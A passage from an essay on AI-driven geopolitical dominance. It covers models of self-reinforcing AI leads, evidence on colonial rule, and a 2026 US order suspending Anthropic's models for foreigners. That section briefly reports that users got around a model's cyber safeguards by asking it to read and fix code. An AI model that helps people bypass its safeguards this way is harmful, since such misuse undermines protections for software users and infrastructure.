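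But security restrictions might not slow diffusion enough. A ban on exporting the AI that is best at hacking would still let a German carmaker design robots with last year's model. Broader bans might not last, according to the 2025 essay, because they would cost American companies a lot of revenue and might drive customers to China. Restricted access would lead to the leading state producing 99% of world output only if the bans spread to most of the AI an economy uses, or if the newest AI were so much better than last year's that last year's hardly counted. Either could happen, but without further evidence I wouldn't expect either "by default", and the more tentative view of 2025 seems better supported.

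### Leads that feed themselves

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) modelled when a lead in AGI would grow and when it would fade. He defines a *decisive economic advantage* as a lead that reinforces itself so strongly that, barring a large outside shock, the follower can't catch up in time to matter. His model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in technology, in how widely they use it, and in hardware.

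In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and the leader's original head start is over. Let $x$ be the gap in technology and $z$ the gap in use, both measured in logarithms. Then

$$\dot{x} = \lambda_x x + \beta z, \qquad \dot{z} = \rho x + \lambda_z z$$

A dot means the rate of change. If $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_z$ are negative, each gap tends to close by itself, for instance through copying. The number $\beta$ measures how much a country's AI improves from being used, and $\rho$ measures how much use increases when the AI is better. The lead fades if $\lambda_x + \lambda_z$ is negative and $\lambda_x\lambda_z$ is greater than $\beta\rho$.

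Suppose $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_z$ are both −0.2, so that either gap alone would halve in about three and a half years. The lead fades if $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.1, because $\lambda_x\lambda_z = 0.04$ is more than $\beta\rho = 0.01$, but it grows if they are both 0.3, because $\beta\rho$ is then 0.09. Copying is equally fast in both cases, so evidence that countries copy each other quickly isn't enough to tell whether the leader will pull away.

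The leader can also extend its lead through hardware, by spending its extra income on chips and data centres, using more AI, improving it, and earning more. A chip shortage slows the leader at first but can protect its lead later if only the leader can afford to expand. A lead can also grow because better AI speeds up AI research, which makes $\lambda_x$ positive.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values, giving the leader a head start of between 3 and 24 months. The lead faded in 20% to 24% of runs, depending on the head start and how fast investment responded. In 39% to 62%, the leader had a hundred times the follower's income within 20 years. In the rest, the gap grew so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30% richer at the end. Of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive $\lambda_x$, 80 depended on hardware and 2 on use alone. In a shorter article,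 also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years when AI speeds up its own progress and 14.5 years otherwise.

These percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose for $\lambda_x$, so they aren't probabilities. Sytsma drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which means about five runs in eight assumed from the start that a lead in AI technology is self-reinforcing. More than three-quarters of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with roughly one in eighteen of the others. The upper limit of 0.50 comes partly from an estimate that automated AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast. It also comes partly from an assumption that a quarter of the extra speed survives copying, but how much survives is close to the question we want to answer.

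Sytsma also assumes that AI can do all human work and that its makers keep control of it. The model has only two blocs, so we can't use it to predict what happens to Japan if Japan belongs to the leader's bloc but doesn't run it.

### Ordinary AI and the frontier premium

Leads look much smaller in forecasts that leave out AGI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, a January 2026 paper by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, examines whether AI will separate rich and poor countries as the industrial revolution did. It collects estimates that AI will raise the level of output by 1% to 45%, mostly over about ten years. If the United States gained the whole 45% and every other country gained nothing, its share of world output would rise from 26% to only 34%.

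The paper also cites the economist Robin Hanson, who calculated that if machines could do every human job, output would grow by at least 45% a year. If the United States grew at 45% and no other country grew, it would pass half of world output in under three years. So whether machines will be able to do all the work matters far more here than the differences between the ordinary forecasts.

The economists' evidence on diffusion is mixed. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9 billion in China. But the Council of Economic Advisers cites a Microsoft finding from November 2025 that seven countries had models in the top 200, with the last of them, Israel, only 11 months behind the United States. Use is spread even more widely. Middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's generative AI use in 2024, although low-income countries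 accounted for less than 1%.

The paper describes the administration's aim as "global dominance through technology exports", which is nearly the opposite of what Davidson thought the leader would need to do. Selling AI to everyone would help other countries keep up economically while making them more dependent. The paper also reports that the EU's share of world output fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025. Over that period, Europeans grew richer and were not conquered.

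Winter-Levy and his co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, sort possible futures into four scenarios by the speed of progress and the size of the frontier premium. The scenarios are Chokepoint World, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Adopt for Advantage. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. Companies keep their methods secret and stop rivals from training on their models' answers, while export controls preserve the American lead in chips. The US government then has the means and a motive to keep the best AI from foreigners.

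Middle powers have most to fear when progress is fast and the premium is large. If progress is fast but the premium is small, Japan can use cheap alternatives and mainly has to adapt quickly enough. If the premium is large but progress is slow, Japan is dependent but has time to negotiate or find other suppliers. If both are low, there isn't much to prevent. As the Carnegie paper notes, speed and premium may rise together, because AI that improves through huge amounts of computing power favours the country that has the most. The paper argues that a position at a chokepoint in the supply chain would help middle powers in almost every scenario, and most of all in those where AI poses the greatest threat to them.

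### The military route

A state might be able to subjugate others long before it produced 99% of the world's output. Bostrom defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead in technology and other advantages big enough for "complete world domination". Sytsma says that such an advantage could produce an economic one, but that neither implies the other. A country with a third of world output could dominate if its AI could disable every other country's weapons, while a country with nine-tenths might not dare to attack a nuclear power.

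*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once the best AI also makes the fastest improvements to AI, the leader's advantage can only grow until it is decisive. That claim is too strong, since theft or sabotage could still narrow the gap. But the military route gives the leader a motive to withhold AI that the economic route does not. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out that a great power that sees AI as a decisive military asset will guard against its spread to third countries. Its government might then restrict exports even at a large cost to its companies. Middle powers could fall far behind because of a US-China contest that had little to do with them.

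### What to watch

The most useful thing to measure is the gap between the best AI and the best AI that other countries can run without permission. It should be measured in usefulness as well as in months, because if progress doubles in speed and followers stay six months behind, they are in effect twice as far behind. It would be reassuring if a company using the cheaper AI could still compete with one using the best.

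It also matters whether AI is speeding up AI research, and whether only the leader benefits. If American companies' progress accelerates and foreign models keep pace, followers are still able to copy the leader. Sytsma would also track how quickly each side deploys AI, how much of its income it spends on hardware, and how much its AI improves through use.

A short government ban on one dangerous model is compatible with wide diffusion, but a lasting ban that covered older models, robots and factory software would look much more like the concerted effort Davidson described in 2025. AI prices and factory locations would show who was benefiting. Cheap AI and new robot factories in Germany and Japan would support his argument for diffusion, which would be weaker if one company could charge what it liked and American firms were buying the factories.

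National income would be a poor early warning that a leader is pulling ahead. In Sytsma's model, weaker measures taken early generally worked better than stronger ones taken late. In runs where AI sped up its own progress, even the strongest attempt to slow the leader prevented a hundredfold gap only 12% of the time if the follower waited until the leader was five times as rich. With the same delay, the figure was 93% in runs where the lead had grown through use and investment alone.

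## How people have fared under foreign rule

Someone who puts global welfare first objects to foreign rule only if people end up worse off, so she needs to know whether Canadians' lives, for example, would get worse if a leading AI state took control of Canada. No state with advanced AI has ever ruled another people. The nearest evidence comes from former colonies, small territories that still belong to larger countries, and allies that have relied on American protection.

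### Islands and the wind

Many former colonies are rich, but this may be because Europeans took the best places first and kept them longest, rather than because colonial rule enriched them. Feyrer and Sacerdote (2006), in *Colonialism and Modern Income*, tried to avoid this problem by studying islands. They collected data on 80 islands, from Palmerston in the Pacific, with 102 people, to Cuba, with more than 11 million. All but Tonga had been colonies, for about 218 years on average.

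Sailing ships needed steady wind, so wind partly determined which islands Europeans found and settled early. Guam lay on the Spanish route from Mexico to the Philippines, and Spain was using it as a watering stop by the end of the sixteenth century. Pohnpei, also in the western Pacific, has calm winds, and Europeans mostly left it alone even after finding it. Ships no longer depend on wind, so wind shouldn't have much direct effect on an island's income today. If the islands with favourable winds are richer now, the likely reason is their longer colonial history.

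Feyrer and Sacerdote estimated an equation of the form

$$\ln Y = a + bC + cX$$

where $Y$ is income per person in 2000, $C$ is the number of centuries the island was a colony, and $X$ stands for latitude, land area and ocean. They then estimated it again, replacing each island's actual $C$ with the value that its wind patterns would predict. The simple comparison, without $X$, gave $b = 0.41$, and the version using wind gave 0.44. They describe these as gains of 41% and 44% for each century of colonial rule. (Taken literally, a coefficient of 0.41 means a gain of $e^{0.41} - 1$, or about 51%.) Infant mortality was also lower on islands with a longer colonial history.

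The benefit varied a lot by ruler and period. Years under the United States were associated with the largest gains, followed by years under the Dutch, British and French, and then the Spanish. Portuguese rule was associated with lower incomes, but the sample included only two islands ruled by Portugal. A century of rule after 1700 was associated with 64% higher income, while rule before 1700 had no effect. Years of colonial rule in the twentieth century looked worse than years between 1700 and 1900, once Feyrer and Sacerdote allowed for the higher incomes of islands that were still colonies in 2000. So even if the study is right, it gives little reason to expect a gain from the most recent kind of foreign rule.

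Bertram (2007), in *Reappraising the Legacy of Colonialism*, found serious errors in Feyrer and Sacerdote's data. The data listed 13 years of colonial rule for the Cook Islands, which supplied ten of the 80 observations, although New Zealand governed them from 1901 to 1965. Futuna and Mayotte were listed with incomes of $21,776 per person, when the usual figures are between $2,000 and $4,000. The data also left out New Zealand, a rich country that was a colony for a fairly short time, and Cape Verde, a poor one that was a colony for a long time. All these errors and omissions tend to make colonial rule look better. But Bertram also noted that Feyrer and Sacerdote had found a similar effect, about 40% per century, in a separate sample of countries that weren't islands. Feyrer and Sacerdote (2007), in a reply with the same title, defended islands as a good way to study why incomes differ.

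Wind predicts the length of colonial rule only loosely, which is a weakness of the method. The F statistic, the usual measure of how strong such a prediction is, is 6.0, and economists commonly want at least 10. Also, nearly every island in the sample had been a colony, so the study compares long colonial rule with short colonial rule. It can't show how an island would have done if Europeans had traded with it and never governed it.

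The study's most serious problem as a guide to welfare is that it measures only the incomes of people alive today. About 60,000 Taínos lived in Puerto Rico when Spain began to colonise it in 1505. By 1530, after forced labour and European diseases, about 1,500 were left. Feyrer and Sacerdote describe losses like these and accept that Pacific islanders may have had worse lives overall since Europeans arrived, even if their descendants are richer. If everyone's life counts equally, a high income in 2000 makes up for deaths in 1520 only if the gains to later generations are very large.

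### Islands that stayed

Some small islands never became independent, and on average they are much richer than those that did. In one comparison, average income in dependent Caribbean territories was three times that of the region's sovereign states. *The propensity for dependence in small Caribbean and Pacific Islands* reports the same pattern in a sample of 105 small countries and territories. A territory might gain from its ties to a rich country, which can provide aid, jobs for migrants and a market for exports. A tiny independent state also has to pay for its own embassies, courts and central bank.

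Geoff Bertram, the economist who found the errors in the wind study, used to believe this explanation, and wrote in 2010 that sovereignty could place "a deadweight burden on living standards". In *The evolving story of sovereignty and economic development in small island economies* (2026), he concluded that the evidence refuted it. If independence had made islands poorer, the gap with dependent islands should have opened after independence. But in 1960, when most of the islands were still colonies, those that would stay dependent were already two to three and a half times as rich as the others. After that, the two groups grew at about the same rate.

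Income figures for earlier years are scarce, so Bertram used imports per person, which closely track income on small islands. Counting each island by its population, the two groups were about level in 1900. The future dependent territories pulled ahead between the 1920s and the 1940s, and the gap held steady while other islands became independent. (If every island counts equally, they were already ahead in 1900, but the gap still widened before independence.)

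So perhaps poor islands were more likely to become independent, rather than independence making them poor. Britain quickly gave up what are now Kiribati and Tuvalu once the valuable phosphate on one of their islands had run out, while France held on to New Caledonia, which has a lot of nickel. Nauru doesn't fit this pattern, because it had plenty of phosphate and won independence despite Australian opposition. Bertram leaves open whether income determined political status or something else determined both. He finds no evidence that choosing independence or dependence generally affected how well off islanders later became.

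So we can't cite Bermuda as evidence that Canada would gain from giving up its independence, or blame Kiribati's poverty on its independence. Bertram also mentions research that found greater autonomy was associated with better economic and social outcomes among both sovereign and dependent islands, though nobody has established why.

A territory with few people is also a poor guide to how a country the size of Japan would fare. Denmark can afford generous grants to Greenland because Greenland has only about 57,000 people. No government today could support 120 million people in the same way, but a state that produced 99% of the world's output could if it wanted to.

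### Famine, forced labour and extraction

The islands that remain dependent are mostly ones whose people found their rulers tolerable. Most people colonised by Europeans lived in Asia and Africa, and many fared far worse. In 1943, between two and three million people died in a famine in British-ruled Bengal, while the British government put its war effort first and was slow to send food. India has had no famine on that scale since it became independent in 1947. The economist Amartya Sen argued that this is because a government that faces elections and a free press has a strong reason to keep millions from starving.

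If Sen is right, freedom from foreign rule isn't enough to protect people. China was independent when tens of millions of people died in the famine of 1959 to 1961, but nobody could vote its government out or criticise it safely. Having some votes in a larger country isn't enough either. Ireland was part of the United Kingdom in the 1840s and had about 100 members of Parliament, yet around a million people died in the Irish famine. Few people in the United Kingdom could vote then, so the comparison with modern citizenship is loose, but it suggests that Canadians with full American citizenship would still need to worry about being a minority.

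Kapur and Kim, whose work Bertram summarises, tried to measure the lasting harm of British rule by comparing parts of India where Britain had arranged land taxes differently. In some areas, the British made a few large landlords the owners and taxed them, and in others they gave the land to the farmers who worked it. The landlord areas were generally more productive when British rule began, but between 1901 and 1988 farm productivity grew faster in the other areas, which also developed more cities and industry. Kapur and Kim also found that districts under British rule for longer had done worse, the opposite of what Feyrer and Sacerdote found for islands.

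The economist Lakshmi Iyer found that areas of India under direct British rule had fewer schools, health centres and good roads long after independence than areas that Indian princes had continued to govern. Britain may have taken the troubled districts first, so to check for this she used the states it annexed in the middle of the nineteenth century because their rulers had died without a natural male heir, which was largely a matter of luck. The princes weren't independent, since Britain controlled their foreign relations and could depose them. So the comparison is close to one between dependence and subjection, and the dependent states left their people better off in these respects.

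Colonial rule also seems to have slowed growth in sub-Saharan Africa. Bertram cites an estimate by Price that institutions designed to extract wealth, a legacy of twentieth-century colonial rule, account for about 30% of the growth gap between former colonies in the region and other non-industrial countries. The cause is harder to establish here, because African countries differ from the rest in many other ways.

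The evidence on income is therefore mixed, because the effect of foreign rule depended heavily on where the colony was and what its rulers wanted from it. The evidence on rights is much more consistent. Colonial governments typically denied their subjects an equal vote, and many forced them to work. People in today's dependent territories usually have courts, free speech and welfare benefits much like those of the ruling country, but only because that country's voters and judges now accept that they should. Where foreign rule has protected people's rights, the ruler has had to answer to somebody for how it treated them.

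### What people choose when asked

Most colonies took independence when they could get it, and decolonisation produced more than 100 new states. But many of the territories that are still dependent don't want to leave. *The micropolity sovereignty experience* describes four decades of failed independence referendums in small, mainly island, territories, and *A global comparison of non-sovereign island territories* (2020) finds little drive for independence in such places. The places that most wanted to leave had mostly done so already, so these votes come from an unusual group.

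Puerto Rico's votes on its political status show how much the result depends on the ballot. In 2017, 97% of voters chose to become an American state, but opponents boycotted the vote and turnout was only 23%. In 2020, with a simple yes-or-no question and no large boycott, about 53% chose statehood. In 2024, when the ballot didn't offer the island's present status, statehood got almost 59%, against about 30% for independence in free association with the United States and 12% for full independence. Congress has not acted on any of these results, so Puerto Ricans still can't vote for president or elect a voting member of Congress.

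New Caledonia voted against independence from France by 57% to 43% in 2018 and by 53% to 47% in 2020. In a third vote in 2021, 96.5% voted against, but most supporters of independence stayed away because France had refused to delay the vote during the pandemic. Most of the indigenous Kanak people want independence, while most residents of European and other descent don't. Only long-standing residents could vote in these referendums, and in 2024 a French plan to let more recent arrivals vote in local elections set off deadly riots. A ruling country can change the result of a future vote by changing who lives in a place, which is one reason a majority for staying doesn't always show that the original people consent.

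Polls in Greenland bear more directly on a takeover by a superpower. In January 2025, 85% of Greenlanders told Verian that they didn't want to leave Denmark and join the United States, though anyone who wanted full independence would also have said no. TRT World's *Overwhelming majority of Greenlanders oppose becoming part of US* reports that in the same poll, 55% preferred Danish citizenship to American, 8% preferred American and 37% were undecided. Greenlanders were split on President Trump's interest in the island, which 45% called a threat and 43% an opportunity.

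A year later, after the threats had grown, 76% of Greenlanders in a survey of 610 adults rejected joining the United States (Reyner, *Poll*, 2026). More than half worried that the United States might use force. Only 8% thought joining would be beneficial, and the rest were undecided (Ta Nea, *Το 76% των Γροιλανδών δεν θέλουν τις ΗΠΑ λόγω του συστήματος υγείας*, 2026). A different pollster ran the earlier survey, so the fall from 85% to 76% may not mean that anyone changed their mind.

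Greenlanders were defending their public services as well as self-rule. Ta Nea reports that they worried about losing Danish-style health care, education and care for the elderly, and that just 3% had a favourable view of American welfare programmes. The polls therefore don't show how they would answer if the United States offered them exactly the services they have now, the kind of offer assumed in the benign annexation of Canada. Most would probably still refuse, but perhaps fewer than 85%.

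In September 2026, the United States, Denmark and Greenland signed a security agreement that allows two new American bases and leaves Greenland under Danish sovereignty. The agreement has no expiry date, and an independent Greenland would have to take over Denmark's obligations, according to Daily Sabah's *US to establish 2 new military bases in Greenland*. Greenland's parliament approved it on 3 November by 16 votes to none, with seven abstentions (CNA, *Greenland parliament ratifies security deal reached with Trump*). The Danish parliament approved it on 19 November by 109 votes to none (Inquisitr, *Denmark's parliament backs US-Greenland security pact 109-0*, 2026). It takes effect once Denmark and Greenland formally notify Washington.

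Nobody voted against the agreement, but that isn't strong evidence of free consent. Earlier in the year the White House had discussed using the military to acquire the island, so lawmakers may have thought refusing was dangerous. Naleraq, the party most strongly in favour of independence, complained that Greenland had gained nothing economically. Greenland hasn't given up on leaving Denmark. A commission on the legal steps to independence is due to report early in 2027, according to Political Wire's *Greenlanders Still Seek Independence After U.S. Deal* (2026).

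The votes and polls suggest that people will often accept dependence on a country they know if it treats them well and they can leave, but not that they are indifferent to who rules them.

### Germany and Japan under American protection

West Germany and Japan are the strongest examples in favor of relying on a strong ally. The United States and its allies occupied both after 1945. American officials drafted most of Japan's constitution in about a week, and American troops are still stationed in Germany and Japan. Yet within a few decades both countries were stable democracies and among the richest in the world, and few Germans or Japanese would say that American protection ruined their lives.

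East Germans shared a history and language with West Germans but had a different occupier. The Soviet Union dismantled many of their factories and installed a one-party state, and about three million people left before the East German government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Losing the war had put all Germans under the control of foreign powers, and how they fared then depended mostly on which power occupied them.

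The American record in West Germany and Japan also owes a lot to circumstances. Both countries already had skilled workers, engineers and experienced officials. The United States wanted them strong because it needed allies against the Soviet Union, and it gave them back their governments within a few years. Since then they have been dependent allies rather than subjects, and have written their own laws and competed with American carmakers. Their success is good evidence that a country can do well while depending on another for its defence, but much weaker evidence about how a country would fare if its protector didn't need it and never handed power back.

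### Rulers who need nobody

Britain governed some 300 million Indians with around a thousand senior civil servants. Nearly all the tax collectors, railway workers and police were Indian, as were most of the soldiers. British rule could not continue if enough of them stopped cooperating, and Britain eventually left. Colonial rulers also needed miners and farm workers. This need led to forced labour in many places, but it also gave subjects some leverage because they could withhold their labour.

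A state with advanced AI and capable robots might not need the people it ruled. It would have no reason to force Canadians to work in mines, so forced labor, one of the worst abuses of colonial rule, might never return. It might also notice a food shortage long before a colonial governor would have. But a strike wouldn't hurt it, a revolt would probably fail, and AI could watch the borders closely enough to prevent an exodus like East Germany's.

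A leading AI state would also have less reason to invest in the people it ruled. Feyrer and Sacerdote suggest that colonial rule may have raised incomes partly because rulers wanted profitable exports, and they note that colonisers also built schools, roads and water systems. A ruler whose machines do all the work wouldn't profit from teaching anyone to read. It could still want Canada's land, minerals and electricity, and the people living there might then be in the way. Their situation would be closer to that of the Taínos, who lost their land, than to that of the Indians who worked for the British. Income figures could hide this, because a territory full of foreign robots might have very high output per person while its people lived on whatever the robots' owners chose to give them.

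A much richer leading state could easily afford to be generous, but we can't infer from the colonial record whether it would be. Colonial subjects did best when their rulers needed them or had to answer for their treatment, and advanced AI could completely remove the rulers' need for their subjects.

Empires also ended. India gained independence after its bad years under British rule, and Germans pulled down the Berlin Wall after 28 years. Studies of former colonies were done after foreign rule had ended, when people had already had some chance to repair the damage. If AI made foreign rule permanent, a bad ruler could do harm for far longer than any colonial government did, so even an accurate average of past outcomes would understate the risk.

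## What dominant states do with their power

The United States has been the strongest state for more than thirty years without ruling most of the world. Its record is the closest evidence of how a leading AI state would treat countries it hadn't taken over. People who want one leading power think such a state keeps the peace. For Britain to stay free with 0.04% of world output, that state would also have to leave other countries alone when nothing forced it to.

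### One great power and the number of wars

In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), the political scientist William Wohlforth made the best-known case that a world with one dominant state is peaceful. He meant that great powers would not fight each other and would compete little for security or prestige. He argued that great powers often go to war because they disagree about who would win. After the Soviet Union fell, the United States was so clearly the strongest that no state would try to replace it by force. The next strongest states would also have less to fear from each other, because the United States could settle any quarrel it joined.

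Wohlforth compared the output and military spending of leading states and their rivals, going back to Britain in the nineteenth century. Britain had led in industry and at sea but never on land, and the Soviet Union had matched American arms but not American wealth. He concluded that the United States was the first leading state in modern times to be far ahead in all of these at once. Geography also helped the United States, because China, Russia, Japan and Germany have strong neighbours, and any of them that armed enough to match it would alarm those neighbours first.

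Nuno Monteiro replied in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that Wohlforth had left out wars between the dominant power and small states. During the Cold War, a small state that quarrelled with one superpower could turn to the other for protection. When there is only one superpower, a small state that quarrels with it has to protect itself, perhaps by building nuclear weapons, and the superpower then has a reason to attack before the weapons are ready. Monteiro thought withdrawing from a region wouldn't prevent war either, because the states there would then be more likely to fight each other.

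He counted how often great powers had been at war under each arrangement.

| Great powers in the world | Share of their years spent at war | Yearly chance of a new war |
|---|---|---|
| Several (1816–1945) | 18% | 4.2% |
| Two (1946–1989) | 16% | 3.4% |
| One (since the Cold War) | 59% | 18.2% |

The last row comes from four wars, over Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, which took up 13 of the first 22 years after the Cold War. But the table makes the comparison look worse than it is, because the 3.4% seems to be a rate *per great power*. It fits three wars in 88 years, which is 44 calendar years counted once for each superpower. Two powers at 3.4% each give the world a 6.7% chance of a new great-power war in any year. Six powers at 4.2% each would give it about 23%, which is more than 18.2%, though the true figure would be lower because great powers often joined the same war and this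 calculation treats their wars as independent. Monteiro's numbers are good evidence that a lone great power fights often, but much weaker evidence that there are more wars in the world as a whole.

The wars also differ in size. The two world wars killed perhaps 80 million people, while the fighting in Monteiro's four wars killed several hundred thousand. Someone who counts every life equally would accept many wars like the one in Iraq to avoid another world war. An Iraqi might reply that the people who die in the small wars aren't those the arrangement protects.

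Statistical studies haven't settled the dispute. In 1972, J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey found that in the twentieth century major powers fought less when power was concentrated, but in the nineteenth they fought more. Edward Mansfield later found that wars between major powers were most frequent at middling levels of concentration, so both very even and very uneven distributions of power looked safer. In *Only the Dead* (2019), Bear Braumoeller found that states started conflicts less often after the Cold War than during it, which favours Wohlforth. But he found no sign that wars, once begun, had become less likely to grow very large. He thought international orders, such as the American-led one, explained the changes better than the number of great powers did. An order can keep the peace among its members and still bring them into conflict with members of another order.

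All of this work has few cases to draw on. Modern history has had one period with a single dominant power, and that period also had nuclear weapons, more trade and more democracies than any before it, so nobody can say which of these kept the great powers from fighting. Four wars in 22 years is also a small sample. If wars break out at random at a constant rate, any rate from one every twenty years to nearly one every two could plausibly produce four, and the Cold War rate falls inside that range. Large wars are so rare that even long periods of peace prove little. Aaron Clauset calculated in 2018 that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically distinguishable from luck.

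Events since Monteiro wrote mostly fit his pattern. In January 2026, American forces seized Venezuela's president in his capital. A war between the United States and Iran began the next month. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) describes it as the first war in which the American military used frontier AI so extensively. Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, in the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure.

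A large lead in AI would strengthen both arguments. No great power would dare to challenge the leader, as Wohlforth expects, and small states would have even less protection, as Monteiro fears. But if the leader could disable an army overnight, it might rarely have to fight, because a threat would be enough. Anyone counting wars would then see peace where states had been forced to submit. So even if Wohlforth is right about the number of wars, people who care about self-government would still need to know how the dominant state gets its way.

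### What the dominant state provides

A dominant state may also provide things that benefit everybody. The economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the Depression of the 1930s was so bad because no country was both able and willing to stabilize the world economy. Somebody had to provide a currency that others would accept, lend in a crisis and uphold basic property rights. These are close to *public goods*, meaning that one country's use leaves no less for the rest and nobody can easily shut a country out. Small countries would rather let others pay for them, but a country large enough to get much of the benefit itself has a reason to pay anyway.

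Lanoszka (2011), in *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness*, reviews the replies. Robert Keohane thought a dominant state was neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation, since international institutions can help states cooperate without one. Arthur Stein pointed out that dominance didn't automatically produce free trade, and that the leader had to strike lopsided bargains to get others to open their markets. Joanne Gowa doubted that a dominant state would always want free trade, because a big enough buyer can force down the price of what it imports.

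An example with invented numbers illustrates her point. Let a dominant country's demand for imports be $p = 100 - q$ and let foreigners supply them at $p = q$, where $p$ is the price and $q$ the quantity. Under free trade, the country buys 50 units at a price of 50, and each side gains 1,250. If the country imposes a tariff of 33.3 per unit, it buys 33.3 units and foreigners receive only 33.3 for each. Its gain, including the tariff revenue, rises by a third to 1,667, while the foreigners' gain falls to 556, so the world loses 278. A small country couldn't do this, because foreigners would sell elsewhere rather than cut their price.

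John Ikenberry has a good answer to Gowa for the decades after 1945. In his account, the United States bound itself with rules, gave weaker countries a say, and passed up chances to exploit them because it wanted an order that they would accept and that would outlast its lead. Randall Schweller doubts that liberal great powers behave differently from others when it matters, and Lanoszka notes how little the United States restrained itself in Southeast Asia and Latin America during the Cold War. In 2025 the United States raised tariffs on nearly every country, including close allies, which seems to fit Gowa's theory better than Ikenberry's.

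Access to frontier AI isn't a public good, because an AI company can refuse a customer in one country while it serves the country next door. An alliance can also leave a country out of its military protection, or threaten to. By contrast, once a navy makes a shipping lane safe, almost anyone can sail through it. The leader might therefore share AI generously and still have far more control over each recipient than a country that only keeps the seas open. In June 2026 the United States showed that it was willing to use that control.

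### Eighteen days in June

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. They used it to look for flaws before attackers could, and found more than 10,000 serious ones. On 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in the power, water and health care sectors. The countries include Japan, Canada, France, Germany, India and South Korea, according to a Financial Times list cited in TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*.

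The following week Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its newer Mythos 5 model with added safeguards. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could be sure of complying only by switching both models off for everyone, including Americans.

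The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It answered that other companies' models could do the same. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the warning came from Amazon. The Pentagon's chief information officer defended the order in a post that listed "international partners and allies" among those whose security it protected, and ended with "America First. Always" (quoted in LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*).

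Winter-Levy and his co-authors at Carnegie write that allies got Mythos and lost it less than two weeks later. That may be slightly wrong. The foreign organisations had received Mythos *Preview*, whereas the order covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said its other models weren't affected. Hospitals and power companies abroad may have kept the model they were already using and lost only the newer ones.

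On 26 June, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a limited group of trusted American organisations. The same day, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, also to a small group of partners. It had told the government which partners were taking part. Winter-Levy and his co-authors write that the government barred a public release, but OpenAI described this as a request. The company promised a general release within weeks and said that government control of access shouldn't become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers."

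The government withdrew the order on 30 June, eighteen days after issuing it, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The government later dropped the limits on GPT-5.6 too. According to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the US government, and work with it on how to release future models. The reported terms included nothing for the countries that had lost access.

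Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, thinks the U.S. government wanted to shut down one model for domestic cybersecurity reasons and used export controls because they were the strongest tool it had at short notice. He thinks nobody seriously considered the effects abroad, and he calls the allies "mere collateral damage of domestic U.S. policy".

Much of the evidence supports him. Americans lost access to the models too, which would make little sense as a way to put pressure on Japan. The government asked no ally for anything and settled the matter with the company. Anthropic and the administration were also already in a dispute over how the military could use the company's AI. But American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 four days before anyone else, so officials put foreigners last once they began choosing among customers. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access*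 (2026) relayed a claim on 16 June that the administration had decided not to give the other G7 countries access. If that was true, the administration did consider its allies, but the claim shouldn't count for much without better confirmation.

Leicht's reading isn't reassuring, because Japan can bargain with a government that deliberately threatens it, either by offering part of what that government wants or by threatening something in return. If the government forgets Japan exists, there is no bargaining, and Japanese chip materials won't influence it until after the damage. Leicht concludes that rational economic incentives don't reliably constrain this administration. In republican terms, such carelessness is a very clear case of lost standing, because the stronger state didn't even have to decide that Japan's interests mattered less.

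The episode also did little known harm. American companies objected publicly, and the government reversed itself within three weeks. That is some evidence of restraint, though the restraint came from inside the United States. The episode would have been a more serious test if Japan's hospitals had already depended on Fable, or if no rival American model had been nearly as good.

On 19 November, Washington began requiring licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because it thought chips might reach China through them. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) says Washington may add more countries to the list. Unlike the order in June, this was a considered policy about foreign countries. Although it targeted China, it made the five countries' access to advanced chips depend on US permission.

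American control reaches beyond AI models. Gupta reports that Planet Labs, an American satellite company, stopped releasing most pictures of Iran and the surrounding war zone at the White House's request. She also worries about a "soft kill switch", where a government gets a company to make an ally's system slightly slower or less accurate and then denies it, and the ally might never find out. Chinese suppliers would be no safer, since Chinese law requires companies to help the security services. Middle powers behave similarly when they can. France sold India fighter jets but kept the source code for their radar and mission computers, so India needs French permission to fit its own weapons. Gupta's examples make it hard to believe that middle powers would be more generous than the United States if they held the lead.

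### Threats against neighbours

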